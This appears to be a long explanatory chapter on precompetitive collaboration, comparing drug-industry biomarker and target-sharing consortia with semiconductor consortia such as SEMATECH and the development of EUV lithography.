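The consortium's first success was a set of urinary markers for kidney damage. Companies had long relied on two blood measurements, creatinine and urea nitrogen, which rise only after the kidney has lost much of its function. Researchers gave rats some compounds known to damage the kidney and others known not to, then compared the levels of certain proteins in the urine with the damage pathologists saw under the microscope. In 2008 the FDA and its European counterpart qualified seven of the markers for use in rat studies, alongside the blood tests. The agencies would decide case by case whether the markers could be used in human trials. In 2018 the FDA qualified a panel of six urinary markers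 for early trials in healthy volunteers.

### Why harm came first

Goldman, Compton and Mittleman, quoted by Contreras and Vertinsky, called drug safety assessment "a major area of pre-competitive research" because everyone wants fewer drugs to fail late. Everyone also wants drugs that work, yet companies have been much slower to share the markers that identify the right patients for a drug.

A marker of kidney damage is useful in developing almost any drug. A company that kept one to itself could drop dangerous compounds earlier than its rivals. But it would have to persuade the regulator that the marker was reliable using only its own data, and a regulator has reason to doubt a test that only the drug's maker has tried. After several companies have tested the marker on different compounds and the regulator has qualified it, any of them can cite it. Much of the marker's value to one company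 therefore depends on other companies having used it.

A marker used to select patients is usually tied to a particular drug. The company developing the drug builds its trials around the marker, and the test and its threshold then affect how many patients may receive the drug and whether doctors choose it over a competitor's. If the company shared the marker early, rivals could use it to design better trials for competing drugs. Exclusive use of the marker is therefore highly valuable, especially in the years before approval.

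The two kinds of marker can overlap. A genetic variant that distinguishes the few people a drug would injure from the many who could take it safely might spare the drug's maker from having to withdraw it. That company would gain far more from the discovery than the others. The Serious Adverse Events Consortium's ban on patents probably helped with this imbalance, because members accepted it as a condition of doing the research, when they could not be sure whose drugs the results would help.

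A marker can also show whether a whole class of drugs is working. The Foundation for the NIH, a non-profit that supports the US health institutes, launched the Biomarkers Consortium with the FDA and industry. One of the consortium's studies concerned adiponectin, a hormone that fat cells release and whose level in the blood rises with diabetes drugs called PPAR agonists. Gastfriend and Lee (2015), in *Pre-competitive Collaboration in Pharma*, describe the study as an early success. Roche, GSK and Merck contributed data, and statisticians at the research contractor Quintiles and at an NIH institute analysed the pooled data. They found that adiponectin robustly predicted response to the drugs.

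This was a marker of benefit, yet the companies had less reason to guard it than a marker for one product, because it applied to every drug in the class and so favoured none of them. People who worked for none of the companies analysed the data, which presumably made the data easier for the companies to hand over.

### Comparing tests after the drugs were committed

Cancer drug companies kept their biomarker tests separate for longer. Some tumours carry a protein called PD-L1, which helps them evade the immune system. Drugs that block PD-L1 or its receptor, PD-1, free the immune system to attack the tumour, and in several cancers they tend to work better when the tumour carries more PD-L1. By the mid-2010s four companies were developing such drugs for lung cancer, and each had its own PD-L1 test, with its own antibody for staining the tissue and its own threshold for a positive result. A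 hospital that wanted to offer every drug had to run four tests, sometimes on a very small tumour sample.

Wieczner (2014), in *Can drugmakers find profit in collaboration?*, reports an estimate that the market for PD-1 drugs would be worth $30 billion. Merck had fallen behind Bristol-Myers Squibb in clinical trials, and it agreed with Pfizer, Amgen and Incyte to test its PD-1 drug in combination with their cancer treatments, even though it might have to split the revenue. A company that is behind is probably more willing to cooperate. But these were commercial deals with chosen partners, and the results were not meant for the whole industry.

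The four companies later joined two test makers, Dako and Ventana, in a comparison called the Blueprint project. Three pathologists scored 39 lung tumours with all four tests. Three of the tests stained a similar share of tumour cells, while the fourth, which Roche used with its drug, stained fewer. In more than a third of the tumours, the result was positive or negative depending on the test and threshold used.

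By then each company had run important trials with its own test. If they had compared tests earlier, they might have agreed on one, which would have been better for patients and hospitals. But each company would have given up control over which patients its drug was for. The later comparison helped doctors decide whether one test could replace another, but it did not change the drugs' approvals. Nor did it compare how patients fared on the different drugs, which the companies had most reason to fear.

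A more recent comparison, of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, began before any one test had become standard. In 2024 the Biomarkers Consortium published results for tests from six companies, run on stored samples from volunteers in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. Tests that measured the protein p-tau217 did best. The companies let outsiders rank their tests publicly without having to disclose how to make them. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test to help diagnose the disease, a p-tau217 test from Fujirebio, one of the six companies.

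Companies have also taken biomarker research further in Parkinson's disease. According to Barrett, by 2023 a group of companies, academics, patient foundations and the FDA had shared biomarker data, run clinical trials together and won regulators' approval for models that predict how the disease progresses. None of these results depends on any one company's drug.

### A drug company's line and a laboratory's line

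Aidan Power of Pfizer told the July 2010 workshop that his company used to patent everything, but that obtaining and defending patents had become too expensive, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011). Drug companies' legal departments were changing their definitions of what needed a patent, though "only under pressure". Power saw even the chemistry and quality of products as possible subjects for collaboration.

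Power also expected the precompetitive space to grow "at the cost of internal development". Pfizer had decided to spend less on its own research infrastructure and invest the savings in consortia. Meanwhile, biotechnology firms were supplying fewer new products than the large companies had expected. If this is typical, companies expanded precompetitive research partly because they could no longer afford to do everything themselves. A company short of money may share research that still has exclusive value and that it would have kept to itself in a better year.

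Consortia did not save money quickly. The Biomarkers Consortium and the Serious Adverse Events Consortium each took at least eighteen months to get going, and Power said that "the political science precedes the real science". Power wanted companies to pool patient samples from their clinical trials. He also suggested studying whether compounds developed for one disease could treat another.

At the same workshop, Marcia Eisenberg of the diagnostics company LabCorp described an industry in which companies barely collaborate. In recent years they had dealt with each other mainly to buy and sell diagnostics businesses. They do use the same terminology and many of the same control samples, often because governments require it or it helps patients. But LabCorp had "rarely, if ever" started a collaboration of its own accord.

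Eisenberg thought that the companies could easily share more about their internal quality systems, how they report errors and how they handle unexpected test results. But they guard things such as the format in which they interpret results for doctors, and even the layout of their order forms. A drug company would presumably share its order forms, but for a laboratory they are part of the product.

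Eisenberg expected companies to find it hard to share whatever makes them money, and suggested that regulators and certification bodies could push them to cooperate more. The kidney markers fit this suggestion, since drug companies had to convince a regulator. LabCorp had no comparable reason to disclose its procedures.

### Targets

A drug target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on. Companies used to be highly secretive about which targets they were pursuing. In February 2014 ten of them joined the NIH, the FDA and several patient groups in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership, which set out to find good targets for Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. The five-year budget was over $230 million, of which the NIH provided $121.5 million, the companies $110.6 million and patient groups the rest.

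Wieczner reports that Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, had wanted more companies and a search that covered every disease. Collins first raised collaboration with the companies in 2011, and much of the discussion after that was about whether it would be good for business. Collins said scientists already had promising leads in the four diseases, but no single company seemed able to make enough use of them alone. More than 90% of the drugs that companies took into clinical trials were failing, at a cost of up to $1 billion each.

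The partnership had also planned to study schizophrenia. Collins recalled that fewer than four companies volunteered when it was time to commit money, so the partners dropped it. Yet in Europe, as Gastfriend and Lee recount, the NEWMEDS project had pooled data from schizophrenia trials and used them to design shorter and better ones. One reason for the difference may be that the trial data already existed and anyone with a schizophrenia drug could use a better trial design immediately. The American project required new money to find targets that might lead to a drug many years later.

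Companies in the partnership may use its findings in their own drug programmes only after it has published them, when everyone else can use them too. Contreras and Vertinsky think this stretches "precompetitive" well beyond basic science. The rule gives members less of a head start than a private joint venture would, but a member whose scientists have worked on a target for years will still understand it better at publication than companies reading about it for the first time.

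Shared targets may bring companies into closer competition later, because several can start work on the same protein at once. Aled Edwards, who heads the Structural Genomics Consortium, worries about similar crowding. In *Open Science*, a Vital Science podcast episode, he says that most research concentrates on the 20% of genes that scientists have already studied. He proposes that one group study each neglected protein properly and publish everything, so that nobody else has to repeat the work. The Accelerating Medicines Partnership could reduce crowding if it finds good new targets, or add to it if all its members then pick the same few.

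### Compounds

Compounds are even closer to products, and companies began by sharing the ones they had abandoned. Eight large drug companies provided 58 of these for outside scientists to test against other diseases, much as Power had suggested, and in 2013 the NIH approved trials of nine of them with $20 million in funding. The compounds had already passed safety tests, so someone who found a new use for one could go straight to more advanced trials. The companies could not recover what they had spent by refusing to share, though when the idea first came up, Collins was told that they would never part with compounds that had cost them so much.

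The European Lead Factory went further, since its compounds were starting points for new drugs. It began in 2013 as part of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, which had more than 40 projects by that year (Vaudano, 2013, *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*). Seven drug companies and more than twenty other partners set out to build a Joint European Compound Library and a centre for screening it, which means testing large numbers of compounds against a target to see whether any of them acts on it. Both companies and publicly funded researchers can use the library, and Gastfriend and Lee consider it unusual because it extends precompetitive work to creating and sharing compounds.

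One reason companies would agree to pool their compounds is that a compound is worth little before anyone has screened it. Most compounds in a collection will do nothing useful against a given target. The valuable knowledge is which one works, and a company has that only after it has chosen a target and run the screen. A company that pools its collection lets others search it, but can also search theirs. The steel minimills that von Hippel studied exchanged know-how in a similar way, with each firm having something the other lacked.

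Chemical probes have become a lasting part of what drug companies share. *Target 2035*, a review of the private sector's contributions to open science, lists probes that these companies have donated for anyone to use. Small firms seem to benefit greatly from this openness. In one example from *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, small biotechnology companies and start-ups had registered nine of ten clinical trials by early 2015, and GSK had registered the other. A large company might object to paying for research that helps newcomers, but it may later buy or license their drugs.

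### The plan to share phase II trials

Bountra's proposal for phase II trials was called the Archipelago to Proof of Clinical Mechanism, or Arch2POCM. The Structural Genomics Consortium and Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit research organisation, led the project and planned to make compounds against new targets and take them as far as phase II trials, without patents or restrictions on the data. BioCentury reports that they hoped to lower the cost of research by eliminating redundant programmes. When a company keeps secret that a new target has turned out to be useless, other companies may repeat the same failed work.

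Arch2POCM did not go ahead as planned. By 2015 the Structural Genomics Consortium was proposing the more modest step of extending its patent-free approach to preclinical work, which comes before any trial in people (Toledo, *New initiative to accelerate preclinical drug assays*).

The most likely obstacle was that companies would have had to share too much of the commercial reward. Morgan, Roberts and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* that open science has been hard to apply to individual drug programmes, and name patents as the greatest concern. Publishing results as they appear makes a compound harder to patent, and if scientists at many institutions have contributed, it may be unclear who invented it. Edwards is a co-author of the paper, so people who favoured openness were well aware of the difficulty.

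A rough calculation with the sharing rule shows how much market size matters. Suppose five companies would each spend $50 million on a phase II trial of the same new target. If they share one trial, each saves $40 million, less the cost of coordination. Suppose the target has a one in ten chance of working, and each company is equally likely to get there first. Each then has a 2% chance of being alone with a drug that works, so it gains by sharing only if that position is worth less than $2 billion in extra profit. The position might well be worth more than that in a drug class with a $30 billion market, but it would be worth far less for a rare disease.

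Open research has gone furthest where companies have little market to compete for. The Structural Genomics Consortium studied a protein that is mutated in diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma, a deadly brain cancer in children. Edwards hoped that a company would turn the findings into a medicine, but too few children have the disease to make that profitable. In 2017 he and others started a company, M4K Pharma, to develop a medicine openly. A charity owns all the shares, and nobody involved in the research receives equity or royalties.

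Max Morgan, who runs the charity that owns M4K, estimates the returns on a drug for this cancer in *Patents & Open Science in New Drug Innovation* (Morgan, 2025). He assumes 500 patients a year and a price of $10,000 per course of treatment. An investor who paid for everything from the preclinical stage onwards would spend $59.6 million for a 10% chance of approval and, after allowing for risk and delay, lose $12.3 million in present value. If donors and public funders paid for the work up to clinical proof of concept, an investor would spend $32.1 million for a 59% chance and come out about $0.5 million ahead, though a small change in the assumptions could wipe out that gain.

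M4K also points to regulatory data protection in response to the worry that a drug without patents would face generic competition at once, so nobody would pay for its phase III trials. In many countries, generic manufacturers cannot rely on a new drug's trial data for a set period after its approval. This period is five years in the United States and ten in the European Union, whether or not the drug is patented. Morgan and colleagues list more than two dozen drugs that reached the US market with no listed patent or with one that ran out before this protection did.

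But that protection starts only at approval. In a large market, a competitor could read the openly published phase II results and rush its own patented compound into trials. Morgan argues that this is unlikely for M4K, because no company has a commercial reason to start early work on the disease, and once trials show that the drug works, it will be too late to catch up cheaply. For larger markets, Morgan wants governments to add incentives for companies that develop drugs openly. The slides describe the early development of drugs for neglected needs as "pre-competitive", which is almost literally true for this cancer because hardly anyone is competing to treat it.

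In September 2025, M4K chose the compound it wants to take into trials. It aims to ask regulators in the third quarter of 2027 for permission to test the compound in people.

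## Chipmaking: from shared process research to shared lithography suppliers

Drug companies began by sharing research far from any product and moved gradually towards the clinic. American chipmakers tried to start with the knowledge they competed on most directly. In 1987 they set out to work together on how to run a chip factory, but within about two years they had turned to helping their equipment suppliers.

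A chip begins as a small area on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a machine shines light through a patterned plate called a mask to print part of a circuit on the film. This step is called lithography. Chemicals or gases then etch the pattern into the layer beneath, and a beam of atoms changes how well the exposed silicon conducts electricity. A complex chip may need 20 rounds of this, each aligned precisely with the rest, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989), a US government review. Finally, the factory adds metal connections, tests the chips and cuts the wafer apart. The share of chips that work, called the yield, can be as low as 10% or 15% when production of a complex chip begins, and it rises to 80% or more with experience.

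Lithography limits how quickly chips can improve, because a chip can hold more components only if the lithography machine can print finer lines. The narrowest line is roughly k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k₁ depends on the film, the mask and the chipmaker's skill. With deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), an NA of 1.35 and a k₁ of 0.3, the narrowest line is about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which reduces the narrowest line to about 12 nanometres at the same k₁, even with an NA of 0.33. A chipmaker can lower k₁ through its own work, but the wavelength and NA depend on the machine it buys from a supplier.

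### The Japanese example

The Americans were copying a Japanese project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting a very large number of components on one chip. NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba and Mitsubishi took part from 1976 and sent researchers to a joint laboratory, where they worked with scientists from a government institute. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, put the project's budget at about $70 million a year up to 1979, 40% of it public money. Yasuo Tarui, who directed the laboratory, attributed its success partly to research themes that were "fundamental and common", according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

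Much of this work concerned tools and materials. *Basic Technology for VLSI (Part II)* (Tarui, 1980) describes electron-beam machines for drawing circuit patterns, an X-ray lithography system, light-sensitive films and a study of defects in silicon crystal. Nikon, then known mainly for cameras, built its first stepper for the project. A stepper is a lithography machine that steps across the wafer, printing one small area at a time.

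By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. Many people credited the VLSI project, though Ham and colleagues warn that its direct effect on the companies' competitiveness is far from clear. The companies had cooperated reluctantly, under government pressure, and once they had caught up, they refused to pay into the trade ministry's later consortia. A speaker at a National Academies symposium recalled almost no collaboration in the Japanese industry during the 1980s. Collaboration revived in the mid-1990s, when Korean and Taiwanese firms were taking market share from the Japanese.

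Companies may share more when they are behind, which would explain this on-and-off pattern better than the industry's age does.

### Fourteen rivals and one factory

American chipmakers were behind when they formed SEMATECH in 1987. It soon had 14 members, and the Defense Department agreed to pay half of its budget of about $200 million a year. A 1984 law had reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Only US companies could join, and Flamm and Wang note that SEMATECH turned NEC away in 1988 even though NEC had a plant in the United States.

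SEMATECH planned to have a factory making chips with lines 0.35 microns (350 nanometres) wide by 1993. According to Mayer, this would put its members six to twelve months ahead of the leading foreign chipmakers, in an industry where a six-month lead was considered substantial. The members expected an advantage over all other companies but not over each other. Research can therefore be precompetitive within a group of companies even when it helps them compete with those outside it.

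Mayer was too optimistic in thinking that SEMATECH's objectives were "far enough removed from the product end" of research for its members to cooperate, but close enough to be useful. SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, mainly on building a factory in Austin, Texas, and using it to develop and demonstrate manufacturing processes. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore describes what happened. The planners wanted two production lines, one using IBM's technology for a common type of memory chip and the other using AT&T's technology for a faster type. But some members hoped to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, and its charter did not allow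 it to sell chips.

The members were also unwilling to tell each other how they made their chips. Ham and colleagues identify this as the main reason SEMATECH changed course. The companies regarded their process technologies as critical to their success in the market. If two companies sell the same memory chip and one has a yield of 80% while the other has 60%, the first gets a third more working chips from every wafer. It can cut its price until the second loses money. Sharing its process would help the second company a great deal and hurt the first about as much.

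SEMATECH's founding had looked like an exception to the life-cycle prediction about process research, but its members did not go through with the plan.

SEMATECH's members were probably more secretive than they needed to be. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the consortium's first five years. *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports that members often found they were protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. A company gains nothing by guarding what every competitor already knows, but it can't find out that they know it until someone talks. Moore thought these conversations made the companies' own research more efficient because they pursued fewer dead ends.

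### Turning to the suppliers

In early 1989, SEMATECH's members told it that they expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. American suppliers were doing especially badly in lithography. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990), their share of world lithography equipment sales dropped from 71% in 1983 to 29% in 1988.

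Helping the suppliers was something all the members could agree on. If Nikon and Canon had the best machines and sold them first to Japanese chipmakers, every American chipmaker would suffer. A better American stepper would help all of them, and none of them expected to own it. SEMATECH therefore cut spending on its own process research and gave more contracts to equipment companies. The change shows up in how much of its budget went to outside research:

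| Period | Share for outside research | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First plan, 1987 | Under 20% | Planned |
| 1989 | 40% ($104 million) | Scheduled |
| 1990 | About 60% ($137 million) | Planned |
| 1991 | About 48% | Budget |
| 1993–97 | 56% ($561 million of $1 billion) | Planned |

Ham and colleagues put the 1991 share at over 60%, so the sources may be counting different things, but each reports a steep rise.

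Lithography was SEMATECH's largest project. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) records that SEMATECH spent $145 million on it between 1988 and 1992, mostly on work with two suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. SEMATECH also bought 14 of GCA's steppers and placed them in the factories of four members, which tested them in production and reported the results.

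The suppliers worried that their own secrets would leak to competitors through a shared laboratory, so most of the equipment projects took place at the suppliers' sites. Although the chipmakers could share this research with one another, the suppliers generally owned any intellectual property it produced.

A plan for 1993 to 1997 made the new division between shared and proprietary work explicit. SEMATECH would provide "unit processes and generic manufacturing methods", which members would build into their own process flows. Members were willing to share unit processes, which are single steps such as etching one kind of film, but not process flows, which are complete sequences of steps with the settings that make them work together. A new long-range plan in 1992 also called for less time between technology generations and more use of computer simulation.

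Originally, only SEMATECH's members could buy a machine during the first year after SEMATECH had helped develop or improve it. SEMATECH dropped this rule in 1991 because equipment makers could not survive without selling worldwide. Members kept the right to order and receive new machines first, but once a product was ready for market, its supplier could sell it to anyone, including the members' Japanese competitors. Rockwell, a member, pointed out that American suppliers had to compete internationally to survive, but every advanced machine they sold in Japan reduced the advantage that American chipmakers got from it.

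Some companies fared poorly under the new approach. Harris and LSI Logic, which had been more interested in better manufacturing methods than in next-generation equipment, told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected. Both had left SEMATECH by 1993, as had Micron. Executives from six of the 31 suppliers that GAO surveyed in 1990 thought the consortium would benefit only the suppliers with contracts. Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992) argued from a free-market standpoint that "even precompetitive R&D has its winners and losers". This seems right for suppliers. A new stepper may be a shared input for chipmakers, but a consortium that pays for one supplier's stepper favors that supplier over its competitors.

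Nor did SEMATECH's support guarantee success. GCA's technology improved, but its owner closed the business in 1993 after failing to find a buyer.

American chipmakers and equipment makers regained market share in the 1990s. Moore gave SEMATECH part of the credit, while GAO was unsure how much it deserved. Flamm and Wang describe John Horrigan's study of how members' share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Prices rose strongly for members that both made chips and built computers or other systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. This may be because investors expected competition to force chipmakers to pass the savings on to their customers.

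### Larger wafers and foreign members

Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, after the government and the members had each contributed about $850 million. Congress had become more sceptical of such programmes, and the industry had decided not to ask for more money, a decision that Moore said surprised people in Washington. The members kept paying, which Flamm and Wang regard as a sign that they found SEMATECH worthwhile.

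By then they wanted to move from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300, because a larger wafer yields more chips, but developing the equipment was too expensive even for the largest of them. In earlier transitions, Intel or IBM had paid to develop the new equipment in return for being the first to use it. Representatives of both companies told Ham and colleagues that this had cost them more than it was worth. Intel's first factory for 150-millimetre wafers reached full production two years late, and a former engineer at IBM called its experience a "fiasco". Developing equipment for 200-millimetre wafers had cost about $1 billion, and equipment for 300-millimetre wafers would probably cost more than $10 billion.

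In late 1995, 13 chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan set up a subsidiary of SEMATECH to agree on standards and test new machines, and ten Japanese companies formed their own consortium. This is good evidence that mature industries share more. The cost of the work had risen about tenfold, and two companies had learned from experience that being first was worth less than they had thought.

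Members of the American-led group saved money partly by leaving suppliers to pay for development. Each chipmaker contributed roughly $2 million over the first 18 months, while some suppliers spent $25 million or more on a single machine. Then demand for chips fell, engineers found ways to get more out of 200-millimetre factories, and the chipmakers postponed their purchases. The suppliers that had worked hardest to meet the timetable suffered most, because they were unlikely to make significant sales before 2002.

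In April 1998 five foreign chipmakers joined SEMATECH's ten remaining US members in a new subsidiary, International SEMATECH. They were Hyundai, Philips, SGS-Thomson, Siemens and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Globalization to be reality at SEMATECH* (Dunn, 1998) reports that the Japanese companies were not invited. Some in Washington worried that foreigners would benefit from research that American taxpayers had funded, so the new members needed written permission to use unpublished data from the years of public funding.

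SEMATECH moved its lithography development into the new organisation. It was expected to be the largest programme there, costing about twice as much as the wafer project. Karen Brown, the director of lithography, said the work cost so much that it "needs to be a global activity". The programme covered what Brown's colleagues called infrastructure, meaning the things needed alongside a lithography machine, such as masks and light-sensitive films. Another group of chipmakers was already paying for research on the machine itself.

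### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Engineers had kept improving lithography by using light of shorter wavelengths, but by the 1990s they could see this would become difficult. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light could allow a large step forward, but it was extremely hard to use because air and glass absorb it. An EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors that are smooth almost to the atom. Researchers in Japan and the United States had shown in the 1980s that EUV could print patterns, but nobody knew whether it could do so quickly and cheaply enough for a factory.

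Three US national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia, had much of the expertise in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In 1997, as federal support for their work was running out, Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a company called EUV LLC to pay the laboratories to continue it. Micron, Infineon and IBM joined later. The chipmakers committed about $250 million, and in 2001 the laboratories demonstrated a prototype that could print full-sized chip patterns.

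The chipmakers did not intend to build lithography machines themselves, so they needed equipment companies to turn the research into a product. Silicon Valley Group was an obvious choice, but it was small. The stronger candidates were foreign: Nikon and Canon in Japan, and ASML, which Philips and another Dutch company had started in 1984. Including them was politically awkward because the research came from American government laboratories. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to do research and buy components in the United States, but Nikon and Canon did not join. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American lithography supplier that SEMATECH had backed.

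Japan pursued EUV through its own consortia, including the Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography System Development Association, which appears in the National Research Council's *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (2009). Nikon built trial machines but never sold one for mass production.

ASML still had most of the development work to do. In 2006 it delivered two demonstration machines, one to imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, and the other to a university research centre in Albany, New York. Chipmakers could learn to use EUV at these sites before they had machines of their own. The main obstacle was the light source, which for years was too weak to expose wafers at a useful speed. In the design that eventually worked, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light.

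In 2012 ASML asked its largest customers for money. Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy shares amounting to 23% of the company for about €3.85 billion, and to contribute another €1.38 billion to its research over five years:

| Customer | Stake in ASML | Research contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €276 million |

Two-thirds of Intel's research money was for a move to 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry later abandoned. The rest of the programme helped ASML develop EUV. ASML said the results would be available to every chipmaker without restrictions, so the three investors were paying to develop machines that their competitors could also buy. SEMATECH's members had eventually accepted similar terms from their suppliers, but the ASML investors also owned part of the supplier and would get some of the profit back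 through their shares if it became very profitable.

Samsung and TSMC began making chips for sale with EUV in 2018 and 2019, more than a decade later than its early supporters had hoped. ASML has been the only company selling EUV machines since then. In 2024 it sold 44 of them for about €8.3 billion, or nearly €190 million each. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

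### Who ended up with the proprietary work

Rival chipmakers were once willing to fund EUV research together, and the EUV machine is now the most valuable proprietary product in the industry. The chipmakers stopped competing over who had the best lithography machine and agreed to develop one for everybody. This expanded the precompetitive area among chipmakers, but the exclusive value of the work moved to their supplier, ASML. ASML guards the design closely and has strengthened its position by buying the company that made its light sources and a quarter of the business that makes its mirrors.

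The chipmakers' early research only partly explains ASML's monopoly. It showed that EUV was feasible, and ASML had access to it while Nikon and Canon did not. But much of the monopoly probably comes from what ASML and its suppliers learned over the following two decades, when others had given up or fallen too far behind. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, far more than the $250 million from EUV LLC.

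The arrangement made sense for each chipmaker because none could have afforded to develop the machine alone, and a toolmaker with only one customer would have sold too few machines to recover its costs. The sharing rule favored cooperation, since the cost was enormous and the chance of being the sole holder was close to zero. But the rule leaves out the price that the eventual owner of the result will charge, and the chipmakers that shared the early costs now all pay the same monopolist. To avoid this, a consortium would have to keep at least two suppliers going, which might have been impossible given how much one cost.

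Chipmakers also kept competing on manufacturing. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH* describes the consortium's turn to equipment as the start of a new business model, in which chip companies shared the same machines and materials and set themselves apart through their products. This fits companies such as Nvidia, which design chips and have others make them, but it fits manufacturers less well. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their EUV machines from ASML, yet they have had very different yields, and TSMC has won most of the business for the most advanced chips. TSMC closely guards its process. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing trade secrets about its newest generation of chips, including a former TSMC engineer who had gone to work for an equipment supplier.

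The boundary that SEMATECH's members drew in the early 1990s has therefore lasted. Chipmakers share the development of individual tools but keep their methods of combining them private. In the formula for the narrowest printable line, they have worked together on λ and NA but still compete on k₁.

### Why SEMATECH faded

SEMATECH gradually moved from Austin to Albany, where New York State was spending heavily to attract chip research. It continued to work on masks, films and inspection tools for EUV. By 2015 Intel and Samsung had left, and what remained of SEMATECH became part of the State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute.

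The shrinking number of leading chipmakers was probably one important cause among several. More than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips at the start of the century, but by the late 2010s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could. If 14 companies split the cost of a project equally, each pays about 7%, whereas three would each pay a third. Mergers and exits had therefore reduced the benefit of sharing, even though the research was more expensive than ever.

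The suppliers had also changed. SEMATECH had been useful when American equipment makers were mostly small companies that could not afford to develop a new generation of machines alone. By the 2010s the largest suppliers had bigger research budgets than SEMATECH had ever had. A company such as Intel could fund ASML directly, as it did in 2012 in return for shares, without needing 13 other companies to agree on which machine to support. To the extent that SEMATECH strengthened suppliers, it may have helped make itself unnecessary.

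Imec survived the same changes. It has its own staff, its own machines and regular funding from the Flemish government. It runs many separate programmes for chipmakers, designers and suppliers, with contracts that specify who may use which results, so it still has a purpose if a large partner leaves. SEMATECH depended much more on a small group of members wanting the same thing.

### Shared chip research in 2025 and 2026

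Governments have since put large sums into shared facilities again, partly because they worry about depending on chips from Taiwan. The largest project in Europe is NanoIC, a €2.5 billion pilot line at imec for chips beyond the 2-nanometre generation, which opened in February 2026. A pilot line is a small production line where companies can test new processes and equipment before committing to a factory. Public funders are providing about €1.4 billion, and ASML and other companies are providing the rest. ASML also runs a laboratory with imec in the Netherlands, where chipmakers have been able to try its newest type of EUV machine since 2024.

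Imec's pilot line differs from the shared factory that SEMATECH first planned and its members abandoned, because imec works on generations of technology that are still years from production. A chipmaker that uses what it learns there must still develop a full process flow and raise the yield in its own factory. Imec's partners can therefore share the early work without revealing the later work that determines who wins orders.

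The United States planned something similar in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center where companies, universities and government agencies would do research together and share expensive equipment. President Biden's Commerce Department chose a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it and committed up to $7.4 billion. One of the centre's first facilities, for research on EUV, opened in July 2025 at the Albany complex where SEMATECH had eventually moved.

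The following month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department was taking the money back. He called Natcast a "slush fund" and argued that the previous administration had broken the law by creating a private corporation to do the government's work. The department said its National Institute of Standards and Technology would take over the centre. Natcast laid off most of its staff. The Act says that a public-private consortium should operate the centre, so the legal dispute is over how the department set up Natcast, not whether companies and government may run such a centre together.

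SEMATECH had also depended on federal money at first, but its members provided at least half of the budget and ran the research programme. When federal funding ended, they had a reason to continue and an organisation they controlled. Natcast was still recruiting members and relied almost entirely on one federal agreement, so it had little other support when a new administration cancelled the agreement.

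In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million of its chip research funds in xLight, a start-up developing a more powerful light source for EUV machines. The government would receive shares in return. As with ASML in 2012, the money would go to a single supplier, which would own the technology and could sell it to the whole industry.

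## How consortium members renegotiate what they share

Even when a government pays for a shared laboratory, the companies that use it have to agree on what each will contribute and what each may take away. The first agreement usually takes a long time to reach. At the Institute of Medicine's July 2010 workshop, Aidan Power of Pfizer described two drug consortia that took eighteen months or more to start, because many parties had to reconcile their views in a contract.

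### Lawyers and the proof-of-concept dispute

Part of the delay comes from inside the companies, because scientists who want to collaborate usually need their legal department's approval. Geoff Ginsburg, a genomics researcher, told the workshop that agreements slowed noticeably once they reached the lawyers. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Toward Developing a Cultural, Legal, and Behavioral Framework for Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), he thought people could overvalue intellectual property and overlook the value of collaboration. The lawyers' caution is understandable, because a company can easily identify a patent it gave away but not a discovery it missed by refusing to collaborate.

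Ginsburg suggested setting a ground rule in advance that providing patient samples and data does not affect intellectual property. "There's nothing in a biospecimen that is worth patenting," Ginsburg said, since the value lies in what researchers do with it. William Spencer, who had run SEMATECH, recalled that when universities wanted to protect their intellectual property, the chip consortium responded by sending them money.

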